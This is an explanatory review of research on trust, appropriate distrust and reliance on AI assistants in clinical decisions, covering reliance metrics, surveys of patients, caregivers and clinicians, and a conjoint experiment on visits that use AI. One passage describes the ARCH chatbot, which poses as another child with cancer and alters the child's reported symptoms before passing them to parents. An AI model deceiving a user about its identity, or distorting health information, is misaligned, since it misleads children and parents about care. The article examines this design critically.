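# Trust and Appropriate Distrust in AI Assistants for Clinical Decisions: Patients, Caregivers and Clinicians

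## What trust, distrust and reliance mean, and how they are measured

In medicine, an AI assistant is software that talks with patients or advises clinicians about a health decision. Most of the newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers in ordinary language. These assistants are sometimes wrong, so patients and clinicians have to decide how far to follow their output. Researchers in psychology, computer science and medicine study that decision as trust, distrust and reliance, but they use these words inconsistently. Some studies appear to conflict only because one team asked people how they felt about a system and another observed what they did with its advice.

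### The assistants and the people who rely on them

A symptom chatbot helps a person at home decide whether a headache needs a doctor. A pre-visit interviewer asks a patient about their complaint and medical history before an appointment and writes a summary for the clinician. A listening assistant records the consultation and drafts the note. A diagnostic adviser uses a patient's data to suggest a diagnosis or treatment to the clinician. Research on health workers' trust has mostly dealt with diagnostic advisers. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of such systems, including a calculator for blood transfusions, a tool that recommends sepsis treatment in intensive care, and medication alerts for diabetes that use ChatGPT.

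A patient who uses a symptom chatbot relies on the software directly. With a diagnostic adviser, the patient relies on the clinician, who relies on the tool, and the patient may not know that the tool exists. A parent or other caregiver relies on both the clinician and the tool, and decides for someone else. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in which people who make a decision take a risk, while people who must live with someone else's decision face a danger. On Luhmann's terms, a clinician who consults a diagnostic adviser takes a risk, but a patient whose scan goes through it without the patient being asked faces a danger. Asking that patient for trust then makes little sense, because the patient has nothing to decide.

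### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will do what they need it to do when something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, such as adopting or rejecting it. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to do the job. People can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness justifies, for example when a patient trusts a chatbot that gives poor medical advice.

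A person can rely on advice without trusting its source, or trust the source and still reject its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. The same customer might trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

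People's reported trust in an AI and reliance on it are only loosely related to whether they follow its advice. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = .425, and accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a correlation of .35 between how freely people accepted biased AI advice and how much they trusted AI in health. A survey showing that patients trust an assistant is therefore weak evidence of how they will act on its answers.

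### How the advice goes wrong, and how people go wrong with it

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the sources or the patient's record. For example, an AI assistant that listens to a consultation might write "allergic to penicillin" in the note when nobody mentioned allergies. The entry looks like the rest of the note, so a clinician who skims it will miss the error.

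Bias is systematic error that affects some groups of patients more than others. A skin-lesion tool that learned mostly from photographs of pale skin might miss melanoma more often on dark skin, yet it would still score well overall on a test set with the same imbalance. A biased tool can also affect decisions people make after they stop using it. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 100 people classified images with a biased AI's recommendations and 99 did so without them. The assisted group made more errors, and continued to do so after the researchers removed the AI.

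Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. It can lead to over-reliance, which means following wrong advice that one should have rejected. Schemmer and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer without help but misses it after receiving incorrect AI advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice that would have helped. In a dermatology study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians did not adopt the AI's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where their own first answer was wrong.

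Calibration is the match between how far people trust or rely on a system and how reliable it is on the task at hand. A calibrated user of a fallible system has to distrust it some of the time. A clinic concerned only with over-reliance could eliminate it by switching the tool off, but it would presumably prefer calibration.

### When distrust is justified

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that talk of trust means little until someone states what the system is trusted to do, which they call a contract. A contract might be "finds pneumonia on adult chest X-rays from this hospital". A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model on that contract if they believe it can keep it and accept being vulnerable to its mistakes. A person distrusts the model if they believe it cannot keep the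 contract and, for that reason, do not accept that vulnerability.

People can trust or distrust a model without justification. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust is warranted only when the model's real ability causes it, and distrust only when a real inability does. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, changing the model's true ability (weakening it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle), and measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, it was based on something else, perhaps a polished interface. Trust in an excellent model can therefore be unwarranted, as when a user trusts it because they like the interface and avoids harm only by luck.

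Trust in a model can be warranted even without high average accuracy. If a model is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but users can see which kinds of case it gets right, they can have warranted trust in it on those cases. A clinician might learn this from the model's reasoning or its test record. Most patients can judge neither and have to rely on an expert's opinion. Jacovi and colleagues accept expert opinion as a source of trust, but note that the expert who vouches for a system is not necessarily exposed to its errors.

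Peters and Visser (2023) argue in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that an account built around trust is incomplete. Raising trust helps with under-reliance, but lowering it makes people less willing to rely on anything the system produces, including good advice. To avoid over-reliance without also rejecting good advice, a person must be able to find reasons not to rely on the system in the particular cases where doing so would be a mistake. Peters and Visser associate that ability with distrust, a separate attitude made up of vigilance, scepticism and wariness. In their view, low trust is an absence of hope or confidence, while high distrust is an active expectation of harm. A person can therefore hold high trust and high distrust together, as when a physician uses a tool every day but keeps checking it.

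Questionnaire data give this view some support. The trust scale most often used in AI research has seven items about trust and five about distrust, and its designers treated the two as opposite ends of a single dimension. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people in the United States complete the scale after each of two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system performed well and the other failed. A statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a one-factor model (a comparative fit index of .952 against .887, where .95 is the usual threshold), although it missed the threshold on another fit measure.

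Trust and distrust correlated at −.70 in that study, so they shared about half their variance. Positive feeling correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, which is hard to explain if trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. Still, negatively worded questionnaire items tend to cluster partly because of their wording. The participants were also watching recordings and had nothing at stake themselves, so Jacovi and colleagues would say there was no trust to measure.

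In a direct test by Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling people to be sceptical of an AI's advice made them worse at classifying images. The 61 participants in a laboratory and 70 online received advice from a mock AI whose quality dropped partway through. Some were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, and the rest received a neutral instruction. Reported trust rose and reported distrust fell after the advice had deteriorated, and the instruction made no difference to either. The experiment is therefore evidence against telling people to be sceptical, but less clearly against distrust itself, since the instruction does not seem to have produced any. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* argues that self-reports and reliance cannot capture this kind of vigilance and proposes measuring visual attention as well, though attention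 in its experiments also shifted with how hard an image was to classify.

Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" to mean distrust of a practice, which is a particular use of a system by particular people with particular powers, rather than distrust of the system itself. Their example is a score that estimates a person's future risk of many illnesses. Independent agencies have certified that the score meets every requirement, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. Paaßen and colleagues think a customer may still be right to distrust it. The insurer would earn more if the score ran high, even if it never does. The customer cannot see how the score works, and perhaps no machine should make such an important decision.

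Nobody can doubt everything at once, so a person who distrusts one thing must trust another. On this account, healthy distrust of an AI's diagnosis also requires some experience with that diagnosis, the technology, or its social effects, such as a history of discrimination. Many patients lack the medical experience. Some have ample experience of the social effects but can't act on it, because the clinic or insurer will use the system regardless. Paaßen and colleagues concede that healthy distrust may keep useful systems out of use, especially because they include vague unease in it, but they argue that the delay is worthwhile given the record of AI systems so far.

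The accounts differ on the case of the insurer's score. If the contract is "estimates my risk of illness accurately", the model meets it. Jacovi and colleagues must then call the customer's distrust unwarranted, because it is not caused by the model's inability to meet the contract. They could write a wider contract, since they draw their examples from European guidelines that include accountability and effects on society, but a model cannot keep or break a promise about what an insurer will do with a score. Peters and Visser's vigilant user does not help much either, because the customer is not using the system and has no advice to accept or reject.

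Jacovi and colleagues also disagree with Peters and Visser about whether trust and distrust can coexist, but less than it first appears. Both deny that distrust is merely a lack of trust. If contracts are narrow enough, a physician can trust a tool on common rashes and distrust it on rare ones, and one dimension is enough to describe this. The hard case is a physician who expects the tool to be right about common rashes but still checks those answers. Peters and Visser consider this physician ideal. On Jacovi and colleagues' definitions, it is uncertain whether the physician trusts the tool at all, since someone who checks everything has not accepted much vulnerability.

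Appropriate distrust is distrust grounded in real weaknesses of the system and aimed at the tasks where it has them. This definition is closest to that of Jacovi and colleagues, because a trial can compare a system's answers with the truth but cannot settle whether an insurer ought to have the system's score. A patient who refuses an accurate assistant because of who owns the data may have a good reason, but the refusal will still count as an error in a reliance score.

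### Scoring reliance

The obvious measure of reliance is the share of advice that people follow. It says little about judgement, because a doctor who agrees with a correct AI may have weighed the advice or may have ignored it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a procedure in two steps. The person answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice were the same, and compute two rates from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

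$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person then switched to the AI's answer}}{\text{all cases with the person first wrong and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person then kept their own answer}}{\text{all cases with the person first right and the AI wrong}}$$

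Both rates run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. The example below uses an invented doctor with 100 cases. It assumes that the doctor keeps any answer the AI agrees with, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
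| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **All cases** | | **100** | **79** |

The doctor switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where switching corrects a mistake, a RAIR of 75%, and keeps the original answer in 4 of the 10 cases where switching would introduce one, an RSR of 40%. The doctor's final score is 79, up from 70 without help. Always following the AI would have given a score of 80, and telling good advice from bad every time would have given 90.

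The final number of correct answers is 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either alone, so this doctor needed two more correct answers. The doctor would have met that standard by holding firm in 6 of the 10 cases with the same RAIR, or by switching in 17 of the 20 with the same RSR. The formula gives equal weight to a correct answer gained either way, but a patient whose doctor gave up a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice might weigh them differently.

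Other scoring methods give the same doctor quite different marks. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten studies followed Schemmer and colleagues, two assessed whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful, and ten used a traditional method that looks only at the advice and the final answer. Under the traditional method, the doctor's over-reliance rate is 80%, because the doctor ended up wrong in 16 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong. But in 10 of those 16, the doctor had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. The under-reliance rate is only about 6%, because the doctor ended up wrong in 5 of the 80 cases where the AI was right. Yet a RAIR of 75% means that the doctor missed a quarter of the chances to correct an error. A rate of "over-reliance" is therefore hard to compare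 across papers without knowing its denominator.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that these approaches all judge each choice by how it turned out. A doctor who follows advice that was very likely right but turned out to be wrong has not made a mistake of judgement. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person, and compare it with what an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information. They then divide the lost performance into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

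The invented doctor followed the AI in 21 of 30 disagreements (15 rightly, 6 wrongly). If each case held enough information to reveal who was right, an ideal decision-maker would have followed it in 20, so the doctor relied on the AI almost exactly as often as they should have. Someone who followed the AI 21 times but chose the best 21 would have scored 89. Following it once too often therefore accounts for one of the doctor's 11 avoidable errors, and choosing the wrong occasions accounts for the other ten. A warning that made this doctor more cautious across the board would not address the main problem, which was choosing when to follow the AI. In a real clinic, the information would often be too thin to reveal who was right, and the highest attainable score would be below 90.

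Experiments show why the two rates should be reported separately. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. For about half of them, the system also highlighted the words that had most influenced its classification. Highlighting raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR was similar without it (72%) and with it (69%). Ratings of trust hardly differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a study that used only a questionnaire would have found no effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but not because people caught more of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily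 be due to chance.

RSR is also harder to measure when the AI is better, because there are fewer wrong answers for people to resist. The invented doctor's 40% is based on only ten cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Researchers often get round this by including more cases that the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, chose reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time. But people may treat an AI that is wrong this often differently from one that is rarely wrong.

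Calculating either rate also requires the person's first answer and a known correct answer. A clinician can give a first diagnosis, but many would not commit to one before seeing the advice when using the tool at work. A patient who opens a symptom chatbot may not have a first answer.

The evidence on clinicians is limited, despite the number of studies. Sixteen of the 27 studies of health workers that Tun and colleagues collected used only qualitative methods, such as interviews and focus groups, which record attitudes. The 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did measure behaviour, but 20 of them tested laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise.

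## Young kidney patients, their caregivers and clinicians assess an AI voice assistant

Treating a child's chronic kidney disease involves years of decisions about diet, medicines and dialysis. The child, a caregiver and the clinicians make these decisions together, so all three would have to accept an AI assistant for clinic visits. In *Understanding Perspectives of Patients, Caregivers and Clinicians towards Emerging Collaborative-decision Making Technologies*, Chung, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked each group about a proposed assistant.

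Researchers held seven online workshops with 19 people from one large children's hospital in the United States. Six were patients with an average age of 15, six were caregivers, and seven were clinicians who had spent an average of nine years in children's kidney care. The researchers described three technologies and showed AI-generated mock-ups of them: a dashboard that would chart the patient's data, a virtual reality simulator for rehearsing conversations with a clinician, and an AI voice assistant that would support the conversation between family and clinician during a visit. Participants imagined using each one, and the researchers sorted their comments into benefits and concerns.

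Caregivers were the most open to all three technologies, although one expected "a learning curve", especially for older people. Patients saw some value in each, but some worried about the simulator and the AI. One feared that the AI would mix in facts about another disease or "somebody else's problems". Clinicians had concerns about all three, including that they would duplicate existing tools and get in the way of work. One disliked "any AI stuff" because it hallucinates and might have bias built in. Still, participants thought a voice assistant could help families prepare for visits, talk with clinicians and get information in other languages.

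### Trust "or appropriate distrust"

Chung and colleagues conclude that designers need to find ways to build "trust or appropriate distrust" between users and these tools. They use the phrase "appropriate distrust" only once and do not define it. Their main recommendation, that systems should make clear what they do and where their limits are, would serve both aims. But they also call trust a prerequisite for adoption and say it must be cultivated, which can conflict with building appropriate distrust. If users learn that an assistant is bad at drug doses, they will stop asking it about doses, so adoption suffers even though their trust is better calibrated.

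The participants' worries also differ in how useful they would be for deciding what to check. The patient who feared mixed-up information named a specific failure that a developer could test for and a family could look out for when reading a summary of the visit. The clinician's objection applied to AI in general, so it gives little help in choosing which answers to check. Nobody can yet say whether either worry was justified, because there was no working assistant whose error rate could be measured.

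With only six or seven people in each group, a couple of different recruits could have changed the ranking of the three groups. All the participants came from one hospital. They were also reacting to an idea that some found hard to picture, and one caregiver was confused about how the voice assistant would work.

### Caregivers compared with clinicians

A larger survey at a children's hospital in Fujian, China, found a similar gap. *Self-reported understanding and attitudes of healthcare workers and caregivers toward artificial intelligence* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 caregivers, 59 physicians and 43 nurses, mainly about general chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. On a four-point scale, trust in AI's involvement in medical decisions averaged 2.81 among caregivers and 2.49 among staff. Adjusting for age, sex and education reduced the difference to about 0.25 points.

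Caregivers and staff were about equally willing to use AI in future care, however, and rated the accuracy of its information similarly. Staff also used AI more often than caregivers. They seem to have been content to consult a chatbot but wary of giving it a part in decisions, like the physician in Peters and Visser's account who uses a tool every day and keeps checking it. Caregivers were less likely than staff to see misdiagnosis (57% against 80%) or a lack of human care (35% against 76%) as a drawback of AI.

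Norwegian patients were also more hopeful than staff about accuracy. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, surveyed 129 patients and 64 staff in clinical neurophysiology, which tests nerves, muscles and the brain by recording their electrical activity. Among the patients, 67% expected more accurate diagnoses as a benefit of AI, compared with 45% of staff. Yet 65% of the patients worried that staff would rely on it too much. The survey also described a nurse technician who used the result from an AI as accurate as a physician to decide that a patient with suspected carpal tunnel syndrome did not need a specialist. Patients and staff did not differ clearly in how much they would trust that decision. Only 11% of the invited patients replied, and patients interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

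A single rating of openness to AI can miss a good deal of unease. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, an emergency department study, 650 families answered a questionnaire. Of these, 82% were positive about AI as a support for clinicians, but 61% reported anxiety about AI in medicine.

Caregivers were more divided in hospice care, which is for people expected to live no more than about six months. Oh, Parker Oliver and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 caregivers of hospice patients with dementia and nine hospice staff for *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*. Many caregivers liked the idea of getting quick answers about symptoms or help keeping track of medicines and appointments. They disagreed sharply about AI as a companion. One would not engage with anything "non-human" over decisions as serious as those in hospice. Several distrusted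 the people behind the software, whom they imagined as profit-seeking companies or careless programmers. The caregivers in the kidney workshops may therefore have been more open partly because the AI was offered for modest tasks, such as preparing for a visit.

### Familiarity and past experience

The dashboard aroused the most enthusiasm of the three mock-ups. Chung and colleagues suggest this was because it resembled the patient portals that families already use, whereas people were unsure how the simulator and the voice assistant would work. They conclude that familiarity makes people more willing to adopt a technology. But they also report that the clinicians' concerns often came from negative attitudes or past experiences with the tools, so familiarity may also make people less willing if their experience was bad.

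Other studies give little support to the idea that people more familiar with AI trust it more. In Fujian, people's ratings of their own understanding of AI had no measurable association with their trust in it. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 20 patients and 11 cardiologists in the Netherlands about a tool that uses routine health records to rule out narrowed heart arteries. Twelve of the patients had no experience with medical AI or similar systems, yet 16 of the 20 were interested in such tools or very positive about them. All the cardiologists had experience with digital health tools; nine were interested or enthusiastic and two were sceptical. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and concerned a specialised prediction tool, so the findings may not carry over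 to chatbots.

How well AI has worked for people probably matters more than how much they have used it. Some of the Norwegian staff wrote that AI systems that performed poorly at work had lowered their trust in AI decision support in general. In the hospice study, a caregiver who had pasted a partner's MRI report into ChatGPT was surprised by how good the explanation was, and then went over the results with the doctors. Both reactions are understandable but can mislead. A tool's failure is evidence against a new tool only if the two share the same weakness, and one good reading of an MRI report is weak evidence of how well the chatbot would handle the next.

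### Sicker patients and local proof

Clinicians' trust also depends on the patient's condition. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at a health system in Atlanta in early 2025, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% would trust AI, compared with 47% for a deteriorating ward patient and 44% for both a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. The three lower figures did not differ significantly from one another.

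The clinicians probably answered this way because a wrong suggestion can do more harm to an unstable patient and leaves less time to correct it. That is a good reason to demand more accuracy before relying on a tool, but the same caution could also lead clinicians to reject good advice where it would help most. Their answers cannot reflect how well a particular tool performs on sicker patients, because they were answering about AI in general.

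In interviews for the same study, five of the clinicians worked through a case of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were sceptical about AI for routine steps, such as giving the first fluids, but more receptive to its help with harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to overturn the survey, but a clinician may well distrust AI with very sick patients in general and still want its second opinion on the hardest decisions in their care.

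Clinicians in Jordan wanted proof from their own hospitals before trusting AI tools. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals at eight institutions. A senior cardiologist would not fully trust a tool until it had worked safely "in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist said that bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics from those in the United States, so a model trained on American prescribing could recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist said that many patients take herbal remedies without mentioning them. The software would then miss a dangerous interaction, and a prescriber might take the lack of a warning to mean the combination is safe.

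These objections come closer to appropriate distrust than a general dislike of AI does, because each concerns a particular task and includes a reason the tool might fail at it. They are still predictions, and some participants were imagining future tools. A hospital could test these predictions by running the software on its own past cases, although that would not reveal the herbal remedies nobody recorded.

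Seventeen of the 22 were worried about answers that are wrong but sound confident, which a junior doctor might not dare to question. But a doctor in his second year of practice, who often doubted himself, saw a benefit in being prompted to consider a blood clot in the lung, which would feel like "a silent supervisor". The doctors who would gain most from such prompts may be the least able to tell when one is wrong.

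Most people cannot assess a validation study, so they look to someone who can. Fourteen of the 20 Dutch patients wanted evidence that the heart tool was valid, but eight said they would trust it if their doctor did. One hospice caregiver would take a recommendation from the hospice team as a "seal of approval", and a Jordanian nurse would go by the hospital's judgement because nurses cannot evaluate an algorithm themselves. Five of the 11 Dutch cardiologists also thought it important that colleagues trusted and used the tool. If each person relies on someone else's judgement, a tool can become widely trusted without anyone having looked at the evidence. Trust can also depend on who backs the tool, and one Dutch patient would trust it less if a health insurer were behind it, even if it worked well.

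### Deciding for someone else

When a parent follows a chatbot's advice about a sick child, the parent makes the decision and the child lives with the result. Luhmann would call this a risk for the parent but a danger for the child. A young child usually cannot weigh the advice and may not know a chatbot was involved.

In the poll reported in Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026), 83% of parents with children under 18 used AI for medical information, compared with 52% of other adults. Parents of young children tend to be younger, which may explain part of the gap, and the question was not limited to the child's health. In *AI and Parenting*, a survey by Lurie Children's Hospital, 31% of parents had followed AI advice over their own instincts, and 30% of that group, or about 9% of all the parents, had done so on a health matter. Following the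 AI was over-reliance only where the parent's instinct was right and the AI was wrong, which a survey of this kind cannot establish.

Parents seem somewhat more cautious on a child's behalf than on their own. *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot* (Lau, Kupiec and Livermore, 2025) surveyed 36 parents and 11 young people in British families affected by childhood rheumatic disease. On a five-point scale, the parents' median likelihood of using ChatGPT or a similar tool was 4 for their own health and 3 for their child's. The median for their child rose to 4 when parents were asked about a chatbot that health professionals had designed for these diseases. Among the young people, the median was 2 for ChatGPT and 4 for the specialised chatbot.

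No such chatbot existed when the families answered in June 2024, so they were judging a description and the professionals behind it. Many gave sensible reasons, such as the rarity of the disease and the need for reliable sources. But a chatbot designed by clinicians can still make mistakes, and parents may check it less because clinicians designed it. The families had also already shown interest in the project developing such a chatbot.

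For the first-time mothers in *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care*, as for the acute-care clinicians, reliance on AI depended on how serious the problem was. Some used ChatGPT for general information but went to a professional when symptoms seemed severe or persistent. One mother, whose baby had a serious allergy, wanted an expert's opinion on everything. Going to a professional for serious symptoms is prudent, but the parent must first recognise that a symptom is serious, which is often what a worried parent wants the chatbot to judge.

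Caregivers also have knowledge that both the software and the clinician lack. A mother can see at once that a note is wrong if it lists a penicillin allergy her child has never had. In the hospice study, a nurse explained that she and her colleagues sometimes have to ask the family about the past of a patient with dementia to understand what the patient means. Another staff member feared that software listening to a patient would take a strange remark literally and report abuse. A caregiver could correct that kind of error, but a clinician would usually be needed to spot a mistaken inference about a drug or a scan. An assistant that shows its output to only one of them therefore loses a safeguard.

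*Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes an invented case in which a parent uses a chatbot alone. Alex, a 16-year-old with kidney disease, needs a low-salt diet. His parent asks a general chatbot for meal plans, but the plans do not suit the family's food traditions, budget or school timetable. Alex starts eating crisps after sports practice, and the family plays down these lapses at home. The chatbot has no access to the clinical record, and the clinicians cannot see its advice. The paper proposes an assistant shared by the patient, caregiver and clinicians, which would help log meals and summarise difficulties before each visit. The parent could have told the chatbot about the budget, but only Alex knew everything he ate at school, so a shared assistant would depend on his willingness to report it.

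*Enhancing Pediatric Communication* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot called ARCH, designed after sessions with 12 children with cancer, aged 9 to 12, and their parents. Many of the children wanted a friend who would keep their secrets. Most of the parents wanted their child to have that privacy but also wanted to hear about anything important, such as the child feeling ill after treatment.

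ARCH has one chatbot for the child and another for the parent. The child's chatbot poses as another child with cancer and describes a worry, such as hiding a stomach ache to avoid upsetting its parents. It asks whether the child has done something similar, turns the answer into a story, and asks permission to share it without names. The parent's chatbot then presents a disguised version, asks how the parent would respond, and offers guidance. If the child refuses, the parent receives the chatbot's own stock story.

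The disguise protects the child but makes the information less reliable for the parent. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the child's headache becomes a stomach ache. The scenario could help a parent understand why a child hides pain, but a parent who took it literally would watch for the wrong symptom. Parents may also not know whether a scenario came from their child.

Fifteen specialists in communication with sick children, from the United States and South Korea, tried ARCH by playing a child and then a parent. No family used it in the study. ARCH ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A newer model would probably converse better, but the conflict over confidentiality would remain. One of the specialists warned that children would feel monitored and stop talking freely if they found out that a counsellor had read their conversations. But if the chatbot kept everything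 private, a parent might not learn that the child was in pain.

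## What makes patients trust a visit that uses AI

Most of the Dutch heart patients wanted evidence that an AI tool worked, and some would trust it if their doctor did. Interviews like these do not show how much each of these matters when a patient has to choose between them. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* by having 3,000 US adults choose between imaginary visits.

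### How paired choices isolate one feature

Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a nearby clinic, a booth photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Respondents saw two versions of this visit side by side, picked one, gave their reason in a sentence, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust each diagnosis. Each person did this for six pairs, which gave 36,000 hypothetical visits to analyse, none involving an actual AI model.

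The visits varied in six ways:

- how well the AI performed compared with general practitioners and specialists
- whether a clinician was present
- what the patient learned about the AI's training data
- whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, had approved the AI
- whether the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious American medical centre, had certified it
- whether the local hospital had certified it

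We can learn little about what someone values from a single choice between two visits. In one example from the paper, the first visit has a clinician, local certification and an AI that outperforms specialists, but no FDA approval. The second has FDA approval and an AI about as good as a general practitioner, but no clinician. Someone who picks the first might do so for any of its three advantages.

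The researchers therefore set every feature at random. Over thousands of visits, those with a clinician and those without have nearly the same mix of everything else, so if respondents choose one kind more often, the clinician must be the reason. For a feature that is either present or absent, the effect is essentially a subtraction:

$$\text{effect of a clinician} = \text{share of visits chosen with a clinician} - \text{share chosen without}$$

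Bracic and colleagues write that respondents were "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician, but their estimate of 0.184 is a difference of 18.4 percentage points. Respondents had to pick one visit from each pair, so they chose half of all visits. An 18.4-point gap therefore means they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without.

Even that understates how much a clinician's presence affected respondents' choices, because in about half the pairs both visits had a clinician or neither did. When only one visit had a clinician, the same figures imply that respondents chose that visit about 68% of the time.

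### Performance, clinicians and outside approval

The table gives the effects on choice that Bracic and colleagues report, in percentage points.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 | 31.0 to 33.9 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 | 23.4 to 26.2 |
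| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 | 17.7 to 20.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 | 17.3 to 19.5 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information on the data | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.1 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 7.8 | 6.8 to 8.8 |

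Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance matters most to patients. This is true across the full range they offered, but a clinician would probably have come first if they had left out the AI that was worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would want to advertise. Moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 for a clinician.

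The clinician in the experiment represents human oversight, but respondents read only that a clinician was "present during the visit". They may have wanted someone to check the AI's diagnosis, or just someone to talk to. The trust ratings suggest that they partly wanted someone to talk to. An AI that performed as well as a general practitioner influenced which visit people chose about as much as a clinician's presence did, but it raised their trust in the diagnosis more.

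People who count on the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes may be disappointed. Bracic and colleagues warn that clinicians can oversee medical AI only to a limited extent, and that trained clinicians are scarcest where AI could most improve access to care. A patient in a rural area may not have access to both the AI and a clinician.

Respondents preferred an AI trained on representative data to one whose training data they knew nothing about. Oddly, learning that the data overrepresented white, male and wealthy people made no significant difference compared with learning nothing. Respondents who were told nothing may have assumed the data were skewed, or respondents may not have seen why skewed data would matter.

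For a rash, the risk from skewed data depends on the patient's skin tone. A white respondent might reasonably not worry about a tool trained mostly on white patients, since it would probably work for them, but a Black respondent would have good reason to distrust it. About 62% of the sample was white and 13% Black, so we can learn little from the average effect about whether Black respondents reacted differently.

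Local certification had the smallest effect of the three kinds of approval, although it comes closest to the proof the Jordanian clinicians wanted. Patients have probably heard of the Mayo Clinic but don't know how carefully their local hospital tests software.

### Why surveys of comfort disagree

Every visit in the experiment used AI, so the results cannot show how many people would rather avoid it. Surveys of Americans in autumn 2026 measured this more directly, with very different results.

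The highest figure comes from a Gallup survey in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). *蓋洛普最新民調* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same survey, gives the sample as more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 primary care doctors. Nearly half of the adults said a clinician's involvement would make them much more comfortable, ahead of privacy, security and cost. Without a doctor, trust fell sharply for tasks such as choosing a drug or reading a scan.

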